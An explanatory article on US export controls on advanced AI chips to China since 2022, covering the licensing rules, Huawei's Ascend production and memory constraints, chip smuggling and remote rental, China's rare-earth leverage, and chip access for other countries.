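The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, ten months before China started licensing exports of gallium and germanium. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI accelerators, and TSMC makes them with tools and memory from a few companies, nearly all in the United States or allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says it aims to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips.

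Chinese chip designers gain Nvidia's customers when it cannot sell to China, but they struggle to produce enough chips for those customers when foreign toolmakers and memory makers cannot sell to China either.

### The rules since October 2022

American rules rate an accelerator by its total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

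Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. Since October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version of the H100 with slower links.

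| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for leading accelerators and advanced chip-making tools sold to China |
| October 2023 | Wider limits that cover the versions Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chip-making tools |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for accelerators worldwide, never enforced |
| April–July 2025 | A halt to sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China, then a decision to let them resume |
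| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some stronger chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access and for sales to five more countries |

The December 2024 controls were especially important because, as Akimitsu notes, three companies supply essentially all the world's HBM. None of them is Chinese.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls by ending the presumption that licences for certain chips would be refused. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Its total processing performance is nearly seven times that of the H20. The rule limits a company's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the number it ships to customers in the United States.

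Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad (Holland & Knight, 2026), but they could rent the same chips from a foreign owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this route. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under American arms embargoes.

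The licence threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance) across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, or about 220 of the newer B300s (three racks). Training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 graphics processors, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to serve some users, but far too few to train a leading model.

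The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This could be a significant gap, because a company like ByteDance runs both recommender systems and large AI models, and the owner of a foreign data centre may find it hard to tell which of the two its chips are running.

Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. By early December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

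### Huawei's output and its memory supply

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI accelerators, which it sells under the name Ascend. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also far more powerful, so Epoch AI converts both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing power. By this measure, it estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

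Huawei's 2026 output depends on several sources of memory.

| Ascend chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips need foreign memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

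CXMT, the memory maker that Hefei backed, is trying to fill the gap. In the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses, CXMT goes from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Even so, if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM, it would make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

The reason changes over time. The gap in computing power is the gap in usable HBM multiplied by the gap in how much computing each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

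$$\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9 \approx 100$$

Even if Chinese memory makers closed most of their gap in two years, Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's.

Outsiders do not know SMIC's yields on these chips, but Huawei's designs offer a clue. The 910C contains two pieces of processor silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. In the 950, Huawei reduced them to about 400. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of pieces without one is

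$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where *A* is the area of a piece and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. With an invented figure of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger pieces would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei would get 1.7 times as much working silicon from each wafer. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, so Huawei had more reason to economise once it depended on SMIC.

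### Smuggled and rented chips

American chips still supply much of China's computing power. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, according to SemiAnalysis data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. That many H100s would provide more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026, though the smuggled chips arrived over several years.

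The company Megaspeed is one suspected route for AI chips into China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

Renting chips remotely has been about as important as smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese users would have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The estimate dates from October, before Washington restricted remote access, so it is now probably too high.

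These estimates are rough, but they suggest the controls have leaked on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot find out how its rules fail unless it requires sellers to identify their customers. The November rule moves in that direction by requiring chip exporters and data centres to check who owns and controls the companies they serve.

### One of China's largest AI data centres

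Huawei's own data centres are small by American standards. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated from the size and number of cooling units that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips filled the three buildings in operation.

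Cottier and Bye estimated that the Horinger site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the highest figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

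China has plenty of buildings and electricity for data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts its data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. The American lead in AI computing power is much larger, which *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates at about nine to one. China's shortage of powerful chips probably explains most of the difference between the two leads, though the gigawatt figures also include ordinary data centres.

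### Running models and training them

Huawei's chips are better suited to running AI models than to training them. A company can run a model for its users on many separate groups of chips, but training a leading model requires tens of thousands of chips to work together. Chips sit idle whenever the data they need from other chips arrives late.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, already runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips for a substantial number of users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged 98,000 tokens (pieces of words). The first token of the answer typically appeared after 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens a second. Those speeds are good, though DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input, which greatly reduced the computation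 needed. DeepSeek's software also works on Nvidia chips, so these results do not show that the company has stopped using them.

Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese companies can already train large models on domestic chips, but they need more chips and more engineering than Nvidia's customers do.

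DeepSeek may soon try again. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Casey Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Each chip is about half as powerful as an H100, so together they would roughly match Horinger's computing power. They would take up half of Huawei's estimated 950DT output for 2026.

### Do the controls hold China back or help its chipmakers?

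Supporters of the controls point mainly to the tools China cannot buy. Without EUV machines, SMIC probably cannot get past 5-nanometre-class chips before 2030. Nvidia's chips already have about twice as many transistors in the same area. Nvidia plans to stack two layers of processor silicon in 2028, which would raise that advantage to nearly fourfold. Huawei also plans to stack chips, but not in its Ascend line until 2030. China's government can pay for more factories, but they would still make less powerful chips.

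Some supporters of export controls exaggerate how far Huawei lags behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures imply that an increase of less than sixtyfold from the 2026 level would bring Huawei to half of what Nvidia may make in 2028. But no factory programme could achieve that in two years either, so Huawei would still make less than half as much as Nvidia.

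Critics reply that the controls give Huawei demanding customers, which state money could not easily buy. Nvidia improved its software partly because AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and reported the faults. Chinese AI companies now have a reason to do the same for Huawei, and Epoch AI accepts that this could help Huawei improve faster than its specifications suggest. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* predicts that the change will go further and possibly put China at the centre of AI development. Guaranteed orders also helped American chip companies in the 1960s and SpaceX after 2008.

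Beijing can protect its chip market without Washington's help, but only foreign governments can deny China the chips and tools it wants to import. Beijing could tax or ban Nvidia chips itself, and it was already funding chipmakers through the Big Fund eight years before the US controls began. Casey Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when licences are available. If Washington lifted all its chip export controls, Beijing could let its leading AI companies buy what they needed and still reserve other customers for Huawei.

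The two effects also differ in size. Suppose, for illustration, that the controls have doubled Huawei's 2026 output from 440,000 H100-equivalents to 880,000. In a Council on Foreign Relations scenario, China buys three million H200s in a year, which would provide nearly seven times as much computing power as Huawei's extra output. For the controls to leave China with more computing power, Huawei and other Chinese designers would have to add more production than the country loses in imports.

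In a deliberately optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that China's memory makers can start 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Export controls could therefore deny China a great deal of hardware in the 2020s and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s.

Epoch AI's forecast for Chinese HBM alone is a reasonable guide to what supporters of the controls should expect, and its optimistic case can represent the critics' view.

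| Year | If denial matters more | If protection matters more | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Huawei's output stalls when foreign HBM runs out | Output keeps growing on Chinese memory | Units nearly doubled in 2026, but a third need foreign HBM |
| 2028 | About 1 million H100-equivalents | Several million | CXMT is adding HBM capacity quickly from a low base |
| 2030 | Well below 12 million | 12–18 million or more | Huawei has brought forward some new chips |

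So far, the evidence on quantity favours supporters of the controls. Huawei's growth has relied heavily on foreign parts that the controls came too late to stop. Critics can point to Huawei's faster schedule, which Somala and Bye (2026) mention in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, and to DeepSeek's use of the new chips. The first real test will come in 2027, when Huawei must do without the stockpile. Extra smuggling could hide the result, but probably not for long. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

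China's industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Casey Hart. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, that equals roughly 10 million H100s, or more than 120 sites like Horinger. The target covers the country's whole stock of chips, so imported and smuggled chips could help China reach it.

### How rare earths limit the controls

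Washington has also held back some controls because it needs Chinese minerals. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to China to restart shipments of key materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. As part of the October truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. The more generous policy on H200s followed in January 2026. Rare earths may have influenced that decision too, but Nvidia also wanted the sales, and the government wanted a share of the revenue.

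China obtained much less than it wanted. Washington kept its restrictions on EUV machines, HBM and Nvidia's best accelerators, which matter most for China's ability to catch up. It made concessions on weaker or older chips and on the rule covering blacklisted firms' subsidiaries.

The November rule is further evidence that China's leverage has limits. It took effect on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen, yet Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban five days later. But Beijing may be waiting, since it can bring back its wider rare-earth rules in January.

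China's threat to withhold rare earths works faster than the American threat to withhold chips. A shortage of rare-earth magnets can close a car factory within weeks. Accelerators that a company already owns keep working for years after sales stop, so a chip ban mainly slows expansion, although providers can cut off rented computing power at once. China's threat is therefore more useful in a short crisis, and American officials have reason to settle quickly. Over several years, the chip controls could do more damage, especially if new refineries reduce the need for Chinese rare earths.

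### Access for other countries

Most countries have no leading chip designer and must rely on foreign ones. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that Latin America will have about 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. That is around 3 watts per person, compared with about 165 in the United States. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14 gigawatts, a quarter of the American total.

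Close American allies can usually buy accelerators without a licence, but they still have to compete for a limited supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM, so other chip designers cannot easily offer an alternative. Among these allies, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have bargaining power because they have companies that Nvidia cannot do without. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

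The Gulf states have money and cheap energy but need American permission to buy advanced AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, a framework for controlling the spread of advanced AI, would have limited most countries to about 50,000 H100-class chips up to 2027. The Trump administration preferred individual deals. In November 2025 it authorised sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. By Cottier and Bye's conversion, either company's allowance would slightly exceed the whole of Horinger.

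Such deals can be generous, but a later administration can refuse the next one. They also give Washington influence over whom the data centres serve and whether their owners buy from Huawei.

Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, because American officials consider the risk of diversion to China too high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The rule may reduce smuggling, but it also pushes customers in those countries towards renting from American companies. Washington has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

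For most poorer countries, the cost of advanced chips is a bigger obstacle than export licences. The 72 B300 chips in a single Nvidia rack cost about $40,000 each, or nearly $3 million in total, before the buyer pays for networking, cooling and reliable electricity. Many governments and companies in these countries will instead rent computing power or use models that others have trained.

### Could Chinese accelerators spread like solar panels?

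Chinese solar panels spread because they did the same job as foreign panels for less money. Foreign AI accelerators are harder to replace with Chinese ones. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, half that of Nvidia's B300, but the B300 can do nearly seven times as many calculations a second. To match Nvidia's computing power per dollar, Huawei would have to charge about $5,900. A subsidy of $14,000 a chip would cover the difference. For a million chips, that would total $14 billion, less than 2% of what IMF economists estimate China spends on industrial policy each year.

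Some uses may not require a subsidy. When a model produces a long answer, memory speed often matters more than calculation speed, and the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar at these prices. Buyers would still have to accept weaker software and probably higher electricity bills.

Huawei can avoid part of the software problem by renting out computers that its own engineers maintain. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei's cloud business was bringing its Ascend 950 service to overseas markets. A customer that only wants to run a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download, may not care which chip it runs on.

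American law is a further obstacle. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that companies using Ascend chips risked breaking export rules, with penalties that could include imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A bank or telephone company with American business may decide that a cheaper chip is not worth the risk, though a government with few American ties has less to lose.

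For now, the main obstacle to exporting Chinese AI chips is supply. Chinese solar companies built far more factories than their home market needed and sold the surplus output abroad. Huawei, by contrast, cannot yet meet demand at home, so every chip it sends overseas is one that DeepSeek or another Chinese company cannot use. If Chinese HBM production approaches Epoch AI's optimistic case by 2030, Huawei and rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba may have chips to spare, and local governments that have paid for the factories will want sales to continue.
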